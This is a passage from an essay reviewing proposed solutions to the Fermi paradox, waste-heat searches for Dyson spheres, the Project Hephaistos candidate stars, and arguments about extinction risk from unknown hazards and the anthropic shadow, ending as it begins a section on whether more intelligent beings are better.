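The charge of being human-centred fits some of the explanations much better than others. The Rare Earth hypothesis is mostly about planets, and its plausibility does not depend on which species proposed it. Rakić's own list includes aliens whose technology is beyond human comprehension, which is hardly human-centred and is close to his own idea. His comparison with worms is also an analogy with human life. Even when an explanation is human-centred, it can still be true.

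The broader question of what exists beyond all human perception is harder to answer because nobody can test it, whereas astronomers can test whether there are civilisations nearby that use radio or collect starlight. Asking the broader question also does not explain why astronomers have found no detectable civilisation.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Rakić describes his approach as "apparently original in scientific literature" and mentions Adam Roberts's novel *The Thing Itself* (2015) as a precedent. But several scientists had already published similar ideas.

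In *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture* (2003), the physicist Gato-Rivera compares humans to mountain gorillas that live in a nature reserve without knowing that countries or borders exist. She suspects that some alien science is as far beyond human scientists as the equations of electromagnetism are beyond the cleverest gorilla. Her Undetectability Conjecture is that advanced civilisations generally camouflage their planets to protect themselves from aggressive neighbours. She also considers universes separated from ours by extra dimensions, whose inhabitants might affect our matter only through gravity. If they visited, they would pass through the Earth almost without noticing, and humans could not see them. These visitors would be invisible without trying to hide, which makes them very similar to the beings Rakić has in mind.

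In other earlier hypotheses, aliens hide or leave. John Ball's zoo hypothesis (1973) is that aliens leave humans alone so that life on Earth can develop naturally. Stephen Baxter's planetarium hypothesis (2001) is that they have surrounded humans with a simulated sky that looks empty. Rakić discusses both, but not the transcension hypothesis, which the futurist John Smart published in 2012. Smart proposed that advanced civilisations move into ever smaller and denser structures and end up in something like a black hole, out of sight.

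In *A cosmic gorilla effect could blind the detection of aliens* (2018), the neuropsychologists Gabriel de la Torre and Manuel García blamed the human brain, as Rakić does. They described a "cosmic gorilla effect", named after a well-known experiment in which many people counting basketball passes failed to notice somebody in a gorilla suit. They wrote that their most advanced type of civilisation could create things in "multidimensional and multiverse spaces". But the people who missed the gorilla could see it once they knew about it, so it was not undetectable.

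In *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), the astronomer Milan Ćirković uses "solipsist" for solutions that deny aliens are absent and attribute their apparent absence to the limits of our observations. He considers many of these solutions "provably wrong or undeveloped", though useful as reminders of how serious the paradox is.

Rakić's solution belongs to this family, so it is not really a new class. Unlike most of his predecessors, he does not assume that the aliens have a motive for hiding, which is an improvement because nobody knows what aliens would want.

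### The argument from a vast universe

Rakić considers it "almost certain" that many superior minds exist, because there are so many stars. But the number of such minds also depends on how likely a star is to produce one, which nobody knows. If one star in 10²⁰ produces a superior mind, the 7 × 10²² stars in the observable universe should have produced about 700 of them. If only one in 10³⁰ does, the chance that there is even one is about 1 in 14 million.

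Rakić fills the gap with the mediocrity principle, which holds that something picked at random probably comes from the largest category. He infers that the Earth is a typical planet of its kind. But nobody picked the Earth at random. People could only find themselves on a planet that had produced people, however rare such planets are, so their existence shows little more than that the chance of a planet producing people is not zero.

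He also calls the universe "almost infinite". If it really is infinite and has the same laws everywhere, anything possible happens somewhere, so superior minds almost certainly exist. This is a much better argument because it works however rare they are, but for the same reason we can't use it to estimate how near they are. Even if a million superior civilisations were spread evenly through the observable universe, the nearest would typically be about 400 million light-years away.

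A large number of stars makes it more likely that minds have evolved on planets, out of ordinary matter, but not that beings live in other dimensions. Rakić uses the number of stars to show that superior minds exist and hidden dimensions to explain why nobody sees them, but the two claims are about different kinds of minds.

### An explanation that must cover nearly everyone

We would see aliens if even a few civilisations were detectable. Suppose the galaxy has 1,000 civilisations, and each independently has a 99% chance of being undetectable. About ten would be detectable, and the chance that all 1,000 are undetectable is about 1 in 23,000. For that chance to exceed 50%, each civilisation would need a better than 99.93% chance of being undetectable.

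In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord raise this objection to the theory that civilisations destroy themselves. Crawford raises it against the zoo hypothesis, because there seems to be no reason why many different civilisations would all keep the same rules. The astronomer Jason Wright and his colleagues call it the "monocultural fallacy" to assume that they would.

Rakić could answer that his solution is different because the obstacle is in humans, so it could hide all civilisations at once, whatever they are doing. This gives his solution an advantage over the zoo hypothesis, but it works only if every civilisation is of a kind that humans cannot perceive. Humans consist of ordinary matter, give off heat and use radio, and any other civilisation that evolved on a planet probably began in a similar way. Even if astronomers cannot perceive other dimensions, they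 could still notice a huge swarm of solar panels around a nearby star.

### Why an empty galaxy should not surprise us

Sandberg and colleagues argue that there is no paradox to explain. People think there is one because of how they use the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961 to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy:

*N* = *R*\* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *L*

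Here *R*\* is the number of stars that form each year, *f*ₚ is the fraction of stars with planets, and *n*ₑ is the average number of habitable planets per star with planets. *f*ₗ is the fraction of those habitable planets where life begins, and *f*ᵢ is the fraction of planets with life where intelligence develops. *f*꜀ is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and *L* is how many years they stay detectable.

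People usually put a single best guess into each place and multiply. A small example shows what can go wrong:

1. Suppose the galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets. The chance that a planet produces a civilisation is either 1 in 100 million or 1 in a trillion, and both figures seem equally likely.
2. In the first case we should expect 100 civilisations, and in the second 0.01. The average is about 50.
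3. If we simply use the average, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 2 in 10²², and the silence looks like a great mystery.
4. But there is a 50% chance that the lower figure is right, and in that case the galaxy is almost certainly empty. The true chance of an empty galaxy is therefore about 50%.

Sandberg and colleagues give a similar example with nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. With a best guess of 0.1 for each, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When they drew the factors at random instead, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

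They then did the same for the real equation in two ways. First, they collected dozens of published estimates and recombined the values at random. The typical result was 100 civilisations, but 30% of the combinations gave an expected number below one, which they treat as being alone in the galaxy.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" also estimates how uncertain each factor is. The origin of life is by far the most uncertain, because nobody knows how much of the early Earth had the right chemistry, or how often the right reactions happen there. The paper's estimate of the rate has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude (powers of ten), but is centred on a generous one origin of life per planet. The resulting average number of civilisations is 27 million, while the median is 0.32, because a small share of very crowded galaxies pulls the average up.

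Finally, they worked out how much different kinds of silence should change these probabilities.

| What people have not seen | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Before counting any silence | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| None within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation that spans a galaxy | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

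Searching nearby stars makes little difference. The last row makes the most difference, because a civilisation that spread between stars could have settled the whole galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's history.

The argument's weak point is its estimate of how often life begins, which spans 50 orders of magnitude. If biologists found a second, independent origin of life on Earth or Mars, that range would shrink and the Fermi paradox would return. Until then, it is hard to be confident that life begins easily.

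Sandberg and colleagues also consider the possibility that people would systematically fail to recognise aliens, which is in effect Rakić's solution. If we give this a prior probability of 10%, then even with the strongest kind of silence, Bayes's rule gives about a 90% chance that humans are alone in the galaxy, instead of 99.6%. The probability of systematic failure rises to about 20%. Rakić's solution remains possible, but it is much more likely that we see no aliens because there are none in the galaxy.

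### Searching for waste heat

Waste heat is one of the few signs of aliens that do not depend on them trying to communicate. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that collect its light. This "Dyson sphere" would probably be a swarm of separate objects. Whatever the civilisation did with the energy, most of it would eventually leave as heat, so the star would look unusually bright in infrared. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev called a civilisation that uses the light of a star Type II, and one that uses the light of a galaxy Type III.

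It may be easier to spread through a galaxy than to enclose a single star. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* that humanity would need about 10¹⁷ times its current area of solar panels to surround the Sun, while its most distant probes would need to travel only a few thousand times farther to reach the nearest star. A species that could build Dyson spheres might therefore soon build them throughout its galaxy.

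Griffith and colleagues looked for galaxies where civilizations might be turning much of the starlight into waste heat, among about 100,000 that the WISE space telescope had observed in infrared. None was converting more than 85% of its starlight this way, and only 50 were bright enough in infrared that the figure could exceed 50%. Those 50 are poor candidates because dust warmed by new stars produces a similar infrared glow. One of them is Arp 220, a well-known galaxy that is forming stars very rapidly.

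Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set much tighter limits for 19,617 nearby galaxies. They treated all the infrared light in the relevant bands as if it came from alien machines, which gives an upper limit on what such machines could emit. If the machines were near room temperature, at most about 1 galaxy in 6,200 could be turning 21% or more of a Milky Way's worth of starlight into heat. This limit follows from the rule that if a search of *n* galaxies finds nothing, the true fraction is probably below 3/*n*, because a larger fraction would have had less than a 5% chance of escaping notice.

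Huang and colleagues excluded galaxies with the colours of intense star formation or a very active central black hole. A galaxy full of Dyson spheres could have the same colours, so this might have removed the galaxies they were looking for. They report that including the excluded galaxies hardly changes the overall limit.

In August, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) published a method for telling the difference more often, in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*. They modelled each galaxy's stars, gas, dust and central black hole together, using its brightness at 24 wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared. A swarm must block as much energy in starlight as it gives off in heat, and unlike dust, it need not redden the light. They tested the method on 1,419 artificial observations, most with a swarm added, and found that in quiet galaxies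 they could detect a swarm that used only 4 to 5% of the starlight.

None of their 129 real galaxies showed any sign of a swarm. They conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that use a quarter of the starlight. This limit is weaker than Huang and colleagues' because the sample is small, but it comes from looking for alien heat in each galaxy.

### Seven strange stars

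Astronomers have also searched for Dyson spheres within the Milky Way, and for a while they had some candidates. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) examined about five million stars within 1,000 light-years and found seven that gave off far more infrared light than expected. All seven were red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, and the extra light made up 7 to 17% of the total.

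Young stars often have warm dust around them, but these did not seem to be young. In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) studied these seven stars and three similar ones and found that they looked like ordinary, mature red dwarfs.

The remaining suspicion was that the light came from something behind the stars. WISE images are rather blurred at these wavelengths, so a distant, dusty galaxy almost directly behind a star would seem to be part of it. In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024), Ren, Garrett and Siemion soon reported radio sources close to three of the seven, labelled A, B and G. Sharper radio images showed that the source near G was a galaxy with an active black hole. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues,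 2026) used archived images of the other nine stars and reported strong evidence of a background object for B and C and suggestive evidence for A. Four stars, D, E, F and I, still appeared to have no background object.

The James Webb Space Telescope has since shown that galaxies account for the extra light from stars D and E. In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, roughly the width of a small coin seen from four kilometres away. Stars F and I may be different, but the archives had shown no more sign of a galaxy beside D and E than beside the other two.

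The original team had concluded that background galaxies could explain only a few of the candidates. They estimated that such a galaxy lies close behind about 1 star in 80,000, but applied this rate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some stars may have been in that group only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. Across all five million stars, the same rate gives about 60 cases. They do not trust that figure either, because other checks would have removed many of these cases, but they think background galaxies could explain all seven original candidates.

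### Does science explain aliens away?

In his novel *Fiasco*, Stanisław Lem describes astronomers who count every signal as natural unless it is clearly artificial. As they develop more theories, they can explain more signals as natural, so it becomes harder to prove that any signal is artificial. Crawford takes this worry seriously and suggests re-examining some accepted explanations.

But he doubts that it accounts for the whole silence. People would recognise many alien activities at once, and some aliens might want people to notice them. If aliens had colonised the Earth in the distant past, humans could hardly have missed it. The astronomers who studied the Hephaistos stars also behaved better than those in the novel. They published the candidates as possible Dyson spheres and did not dismiss D and E until they had pictures of the galaxies.

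Crawford thinks the past deserves more attention than it gets. Suppose one civilisation arises in the galaxy each year and lasts 1,000 years. Only about 1,000 would exist now, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, so we should not be surprised to have heard from none of them. But about 10 billion would have existed over the galaxy's history, roughly one for every ten stars, and it would be odd if none had ever interfered with life on Earth. Crawford concludes that either they are deliberately leaving Earth alone or civilisations have always been very rare, and he leans towards rarity.

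He also describes a way to test for hidden civilisations. Mining and spaceflight produce debris, and starlight pushes the smallest specks into interstellar space. Aliens who had quarantined the Earth might be unable to stop this dust from drifting in. Some of it would land on the Moon, where people could search the soil for tiny grains of unusual alloys. If a thorough search found none, that would be evidence against a galaxy full of hidden spacefarers, but not against Rakić's beings in other dimensions, who might leave no debris.

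### AI and the silence

The astronomer Michael Garrett suggested in 2024 that AI may end most civilisations. He argued that a civilisation is likely to build superintelligent AI before it settles other planets, when a single disaster could still destroy all of it. He estimated that technological civilisations typically last less than 200 years. If one arose in the galaxy each year, fewer than 200 would exist at any time, and we would probably not have noticed any of them.

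This explanation also has to apply to nearly every civilisation. If there had been 10 billion civilisations and one in a million had settled other planets in time, 10,000 would have escaped. The silence is also poor evidence for Garrett's theory. In calculations by Sandberg and colleagues, accounting for the silence cuts the median estimate of how long civilisations last by about half at most, but it cuts the estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷.

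Another objection is that if an AI destroyed its makers and survived, their planet would still have an intelligence on it. *Why We Might Miss Extraterrestrial Life*, by the astronomer Seth Shostak, mentions arguments that most alien intelligences are machines. Machines do not need air or water and could travel for thousands of years, so they should spread between stars more easily than their makers. Garrett's theory works better if the AI is destroyed too, for instance in a war fought with automated weapons, a possibility he allows for.

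The surviving machines might also be quiet, because they have no wish to expand or because they run at very low temperatures, where Landauer's bound lets them do more computing with the same energy. In 2017 Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković suggested that advanced civilisations could be asleep, waiting for the universe to cool. Charles Bennett and others replied that such civilisations would gain nothing by waiting, because they could do just as much computing now. Sleeping machines would also have a reason to stop the stars from wasting fuel in the meantime, and astronomers would probably notice if they did.

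Cold machines still give off heat, though at longer wavelengths. In 2016 the astronomer Brian Lacki looked for whole galaxies enclosed in material only slightly warmer than the background radiation of space. He found none in a survey of about three million galaxies, as Curtis and colleagues recount. *Slysh haloes* (2026) considers machines around nearby stars at 5 to 30 degrees above absolute zero. Machines that used between a ten-millionth and a hundred-thousandth of their star's light could show up in existing surveys.

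A ten-millionth of the light from a star like the Sun is about two million times the power humanity uses. A machine civilisation with modest needs could therefore be orbiting a nearby star without anyone knowing. It is much less likely that every machine civilisation has had modest needs, because a single one that kept expanding could have filled its galaxy with heat.

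## How likely is extinction from a cause we cannot identify?

A quiet machine civilisation near the Sun would be one danger that nobody has identified, and there could be others that involve no mind at all. Torres argues that people should think extinction more likely because of such dangers. The argument has five steps:

1. A brain can know about something only if it can form a concept of it.
2. Human brains evolved, as chipmunks' brains did, so there are probably things that humans cannot form concepts of.
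3. Some of those things could destroy humanity.
4. Humanity's survival so far is no evidence that such hazards are rare, because only survivors can ask about them.
5. People should therefore raise their estimates of the total risk of extinction, whatever those estimates are now.

Step 2 relies on cognitive closure, which is plausible in a moderate form. But our inability to conceive of a hazard does not make it more common. Gamma-ray bursts were just as rare before astronomers discovered them in the 1960s.

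Someone who estimates the total risk by adding up the known causes should add something for causes missing from the list. But someone who has already made a generous allowance for unknown causes has no reason to increase it, so step 5 is too strong. If people could estimate the risk from how long humans have survived, their estimate would already include every cause present during that time, whether or not anyone could conceive of it. Torres's argument therefore depends heavily on step 4, which rules out such estimates.

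### Unknown for now, or unknown for good

*We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation* (Torres, 2015) describes several ways of being ignorant of a danger. A man in Florida who ignores the news may drive into a hurricane that everyone else knew about. Many early motorists welcomed the car because it would rid cities of horse manure, and had little chance of knowing how it would affect the climate. A dog in Hiroshima in August 1945 could never have understood that an atomic bomb was about to hit the city.

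Suppose physicists plan to run a dangerous experiment in six years but will need ten years to develop the theory that would reveal the danger. Humans could eventually understand this danger, so faster research could save everyone. Faster research would not help if the theory required concepts that no human could form.

Torres thinks this reasoning has the same lesson as the original Doomsday Argument but is far more robust. The original, which *Universal Doomsday* (2013) summarises, is about how many people will ever live. Suppose the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and roughly 100 billion have been born so far. Suppose also that you are equally likely to be any of the people who ever live. You are then certain to be among the first 200 billion if the total is small, but have only a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is large. Your early place therefore multiplies the odds of the smaller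 total by 1,000. A common reply is that the larger total also offers 1,000 times as many chances for you to exist, which cancels the effect exactly. Torres's argument avoids this dispute because it does not depend on anyone's place in the order of births.

### Estimating a risk without knowing its cause

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the natural risk of extinction from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction each year is *m*, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *m*)ᵀ, or very nearly e⁻ᵐᵀ.

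1. If *m* were 1 in 87,000, then *mT* would be about 2.3, and humans would have had a 10% chance of surviving for 200,000 years.
2. If *m* were 1 in 14,000, then *mT* would be about 14.3, and the chance would have been less than one in a million.
3. Over a century, these annual risks add up to about 0.11% and 0.71%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude from humanity's survival for at least 200,000 years that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Using older fossils to date humanity's origin gives tighter limits.

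| Record of survival | Risk is probably below | Risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, 200,000 years (fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 a year (0.11% a century) | 1 in 14,000 a year (0.71% a century) |
| Modern humans, 315,000 years (fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 a year (0.07% a century) | 1 in 23,000 a year (0.43% a century) |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 a year (0.01% a century) | 1 in 140,000 a year (0.07% a century) |

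The 10% is the chance that humans would have survived this long if the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year. The chance that the risk really is that high is different, because it also depends on a prior. But only an extreme prior would make much difference to the higher limit, an annual risk of 1 in 14,000. Someone who starts out thinking that this risk is just as likely as a negligible one should favour the negligible risk by about 1.6 million to 1 after taking 200,000 years of survival into account.

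This method requires no list of hazards. For nearly all of those 200,000 years, humans had no concept of a supernova or a virus, yet the record reflects the danger from both. It would also reflect a hazard that humans could never conceive of, as long as that hazard was at least as likely to strike in the past as it is now.

Other species provide a check. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or about 0.02% a century for a typical species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen about once every 17,000 years, but most probably do not threaten human survival. Human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the past two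 million years, 74,000 years ago.

### Looking for evidence outside our own survival

Torres would reply that the human record is worthless as evidence, because nobody could have discovered that humans had died out. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) start with the same worry in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*. They argue that even if something sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, observers would still find themselves in a region that had so far escaped. They therefore looked for evidence that does not depend on the Earth's survival.

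The survival of the planets is part of this evidence. Physicists considered whether a particle accelerator might create a black hole or a lump of "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. Particles from space cause similar collisions naturally, yet none of the solar system's eight planets has become a black hole or strange matter in 4.6 billion years.

Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, is harder to rule out. It would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming, so Tegmark and Bostrom estimated its frequency from when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

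As a simplified example, suppose that equal numbers of habitable planets form 5 billion and 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and that vacuum decay destroys a region after a billion years on average. A region is then about 55 times (e⁴) as likely to last long enough to produce observers on an early planet as on a late one, so only about 1 observer in 56 would live on a late planet. If we live on one, vacuum decay is probably rarer than the example assumes.

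Tegmark and Bostrom use a more realistic model of when planets form and conclude with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years, a risk of at most 1 in 10 million per century. They add that natural events should trigger disasters of this kind at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which limits the risk from accelerators to one in a trillion per year. Physicists can therefore limit how dangerous an experiment could be without a theory that explains the danger, provided that the same process occurs in nature.

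Tegmark and Bostrom's list of hazards also includes a "hostile space-colonizing robot race", which could be an undetected intelligence. But Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, points out that we can infer nothing about such a race from the Earth's age. Vacuum decay could destroy a region before planets formed there, whereas robots would be more likely to colonise existing planets than to wait aeons for new ones to form. If a hazard threatens only existing planets, an early planet and a late one are equally likely to survive their first 4.6 billion years, so observers have no reason to expect an early planet, however common the hazard is. Kent also notes that under cautious assumptions nature might trigger disasters only 10 times as often as accelerators, instead of 1,000 times.

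This gap is serious for anyone worried about unseen minds. Estimates of the danger from colonising robots have to rely on the history of life on Earth, and a bias in that history could make them wrong.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on the historical record will systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that can wipe out observers. The "shadow" consists of the histories that no survivor could discover.

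In one example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Of 100 such planets, 50 would have no eruption in a given period, 5 would have one that humans survived, and 45 would have one that killed everyone. Only 5 of the 55 surviving populations would find an eruption in their records, so the survivors would estimate that eruptions happen in 1 period out of 11, when the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

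The arithmetic is correct, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it leaves out important evidence. If such deadly eruptions were common, people would rarely survive for long, so a long history is itself evidence that the eruptions are rare. Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. The table compares the probability of this history if the true chance of an eruption in each period were 1 in 2 and if it were 1 in 11.

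| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| The record shows exactly one eruption, given that they survived | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

If people take their survival for granted, finding one eruption favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But the fact that people survived favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1, so the evidence as a whole favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. A person deciding whether a coin's chance of heads was 1 in 2 or 1 in 11 would have exactly the same evidence after getting one head in 11 tosses. The eruptions are probably about as frequent as they look.

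Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a planet with no extinction risk. Jill would exist even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow. She should conclude that the true rate of eruptions is close to the recorded one. Jack, a human who knows the same history, should agree with her. He could not have discovered an eruption in his past that killed everyone, but Thomas argues that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence.

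Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tried to correct their estimates for this kind of bias. If a species always took exactly 200,000 years to develop science, every scientist would find at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous the world was. If the time varied, most scientists in a very dangerous world would belong to species that developed science unusually early, so they would find a short record of survival. In the simplest model with a variable time, the correction less than doubled the estimated limits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt that the time is fixed, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and Western Asia.

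Thomas thinks the original limits need no correction even if the time is fixed. If humans could not develop science in less than 200,000 years, then having science shows that they survived at least that long, which would have been very unlikely in a dangerous world.

Thomas's conclusion depends on a disputed assumption about how to reason when chance events determine how many people exist, but other writers reach it in different ways. Crisford (2022) had already raised a similar objection in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. Taylor argues in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* that the shadow disappears under both standard rules for such cases. Under one rule, people reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers. Under the other, they favour theories that make their own existence more likely. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) combine elements of both rules in *On the foundations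 of anthropic reasoning*, a study of life in the universe. Like Thomas, they insist that people should use all the evidence they have.

Thomas has the better argument, because a species should not ignore evidence about how dangerous its world is. A defender of the shadow could still reply that in a large enough universe, somebody would survive at any level of risk. But this reply supports the shadow only if science always takes a very long time to develop and people ignore how few species would last that long.

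Someone who disagrees can still use the extinction rates of other mammals, which fit the limits and do not depend on whether humans survived. Those rates would not reveal a hazard that destroyed all life on a planet at once. But for most natural hazards, we have two independent reasons to reject step 4 of Torres's argument. If those hazards, including any that humans cannot understand, are no more common now than in the past, their total risk is probably below 0.11% a century.

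### New dangers

Humanity's survival record is a poor guide to new dangers. In 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy thought the odds of nuclear war were "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious limit on the natural risk, 1 in 14,000 a year. New conditions can also make an old hazard worse, as when air travel spreads a disease.

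The same problem affects Torres's example of the dog in Hiroshima. Dogs had lived alongside humans for more than 10,000 years, but that record of survival gave no warning of the bomb because nuclear weapons were new, not because dogs could not understand them.

When *Homo sapiens* arrived, Neanderthals had been a separate lineage for about 500,000 years and could have used the same formula to conclude that their risk of extinction was probably below 0.05% a century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction, which makes this the closest precedent for destruction by a more capable mind, although the Neanderthals could see *Homo sapiens*.

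An unseen intelligence could also have become dangerous only recently, for example if it ignored humans until they began using radio. People have had powerful radio transmitters for about a century. If such an intelligence had a 2.3% chance of destroying humanity each year, or 90% per century, humanity would still have had a 10% chance of surviving this long. A hundred years of survival is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. Many possible listeners have also had no chance to respond. Planetary radar is detectable from farther away than Earth's other signals, but the first beams left in the 1960s and have travelled only about 65 light-years.

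### Risks that nobody has thought of

If scientists in 1930 had tried to list the dangers of the next hundred years, they would have missed most of the ones that worry people today. Physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938, and scientists did not recognise until the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter. Some people who study existential risk argue that the most recently discovered dangers seem to be the greatest, and that future technology may therefore bring even worse ones that nobody has imagined.

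One objection is that new dangers often look worse than they are. Physicists worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere until they calculated that it could not. People forget many false alarms like this, and a list of today's risks includes recent fears that nobody has had time to dismiss. Developing several more powerful technologies without disaster would also be a reason to worry less about the next one. Some supposedly unknown risks may turn out to be new versions of familiar ones, such as an unexpected way for AI to cause a catastrophe.

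The objection makes the apparent trend much less convincing, but it does not show that the list is complete. Nuclear weapons were a real danger that few people in 1930 had foreseen. It is therefore reasonable to allow for unforeseen risks, but we cannot work out from history how much to allow.

The philosopher Toby Ord, one of Snyder-Beattie's co-authors, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that unforeseen human-made risks have about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He gave 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human goals. His estimate for unforeseen risks is about 30 times the 0.11% limit on natural extinction, although it also covers catastrophes that would leave survivors.

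Ord has said his estimate would be higher if he did not expect humanity to work harder to reduce such risks. When he revisited the book in a 2024 talk, he concentrated on climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. The figure for unforeseen risks is best read as one expert's judgement in 2020.

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation, gives its "Unknown Consequences" category a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. This is at least ten times the chance it gives any other risk it estimated except AI, but only about a thirtieth of Ord's later figure. The categories are not quite the same, but such a large difference suggests that there is little evidence to go on.

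### How much of the risk comes from minds?

Very little of either figure concerns unseen minds. According to Vice, the Global Challenges Foundation's examples of unknown consequences include deadly aliens, animals that experiments have made more intelligent than people, and a video game so addictive that players die rather than pause it. Ord's figure covers only human-made risks, so it would include a hostile alien civilisation only if human technology had provoked it.

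If one in 100 of Ord's unforeseen catastrophes came from an undetected intelligence, the chance of such a catastrophe this century would be about 1 in 3,000. If the proportion were one in a million, the chance would be about 1 in 30 million. Ord's total gives no reason to prefer either proportion.

If an intelligence had always been a threat, the limit on natural risks would apply to it instead. That 0.11% limit covers the combined risk from such an intelligence, asteroids, volcanoes, diseases and every other natural hazard. Scientists have traced some mass extinctions to an asteroid or volcanic eruptions, but have never traced one to a nonhuman intelligence.

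AI is the clearest case of a mind that could be a serious new danger, but people have already foreseen that danger. Ord estimated its risk separately from unforeseen risks, so including it in both estimates would count it twice.

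## Would a superior unseen intelligence be a danger or a benefit?

The danger from an unseen mind would depend on what it wants as well as what it can do. Rakić and Katić divide unseen sentient beings into four cases, according to whether they are superior or inferior to humans in cognition and in morality.

| Case | Cognition | Morality | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superior | Inferior | The most serious danger | They could find humans and might harm them for gain or for pleasure, and humans could do little about it |
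| 2 | Inferior | Superior | No danger, perhaps a benefit | They would probably never detect humans, who could only gain from their example if they did |
| 3 | Inferior | Inferior | An extremely minor danger | They would probably never detect humans and could hardly harm them |
| 4 | Superior | Superior | A danger and an opportunity | They would probably respect humans, but might sacrifice them |

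In their conclusion, Rakić and Katić partly swap cases 2 and 3. They list the two as above, but then discuss case 2 as if its beings might be morally inferior and case 3 as if its beings were morally superior. The mistake hardly affects their verdicts, because they dismiss both cases by arguing that less intelligent beings could not find or hurt humans.

Those grounds are mistaken, as the history of plague shows. Rats, which are sentient, helped spread the plague that killed millions of people in India from 1896, and they would have been just as infectious if they had been morally superior. It would therefore not help Rakić and Katić to reply that plague bacteria are not sentient.

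Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, consider what would happen if aliens brought a disease. Few diseases on Earth are both extremely contagious and extremely deadly, because such a disease would soon run out of hosts. An alien disease could be mild in its usual hosts and still devastate humans, who would have no immunity. It might also be harmless to humans, since it would have evolved without humans to infect.

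Superior intelligence still deserves most of the attention. Humans have had radio for only about a century, so Baum and colleagues expect any civilisation we meet to be much older and more capable. The outcome would then depend mainly on what that civilisation wanted.

Rakić and Katić use "morally superior" in two ways. In case 2 it means acting on one's own principles, which humans often fail to do. In case 4 it mostly means caring about more kinds of beings. A fanatic who always acts on cruel principles would be superior in the first sense and inferior in the second. The four cases also leave out beings whose values are so different from ours that "better" and "worse" hardly apply, although the paper mentions this possibility in a footnote.

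### Are more intelligent beings better?

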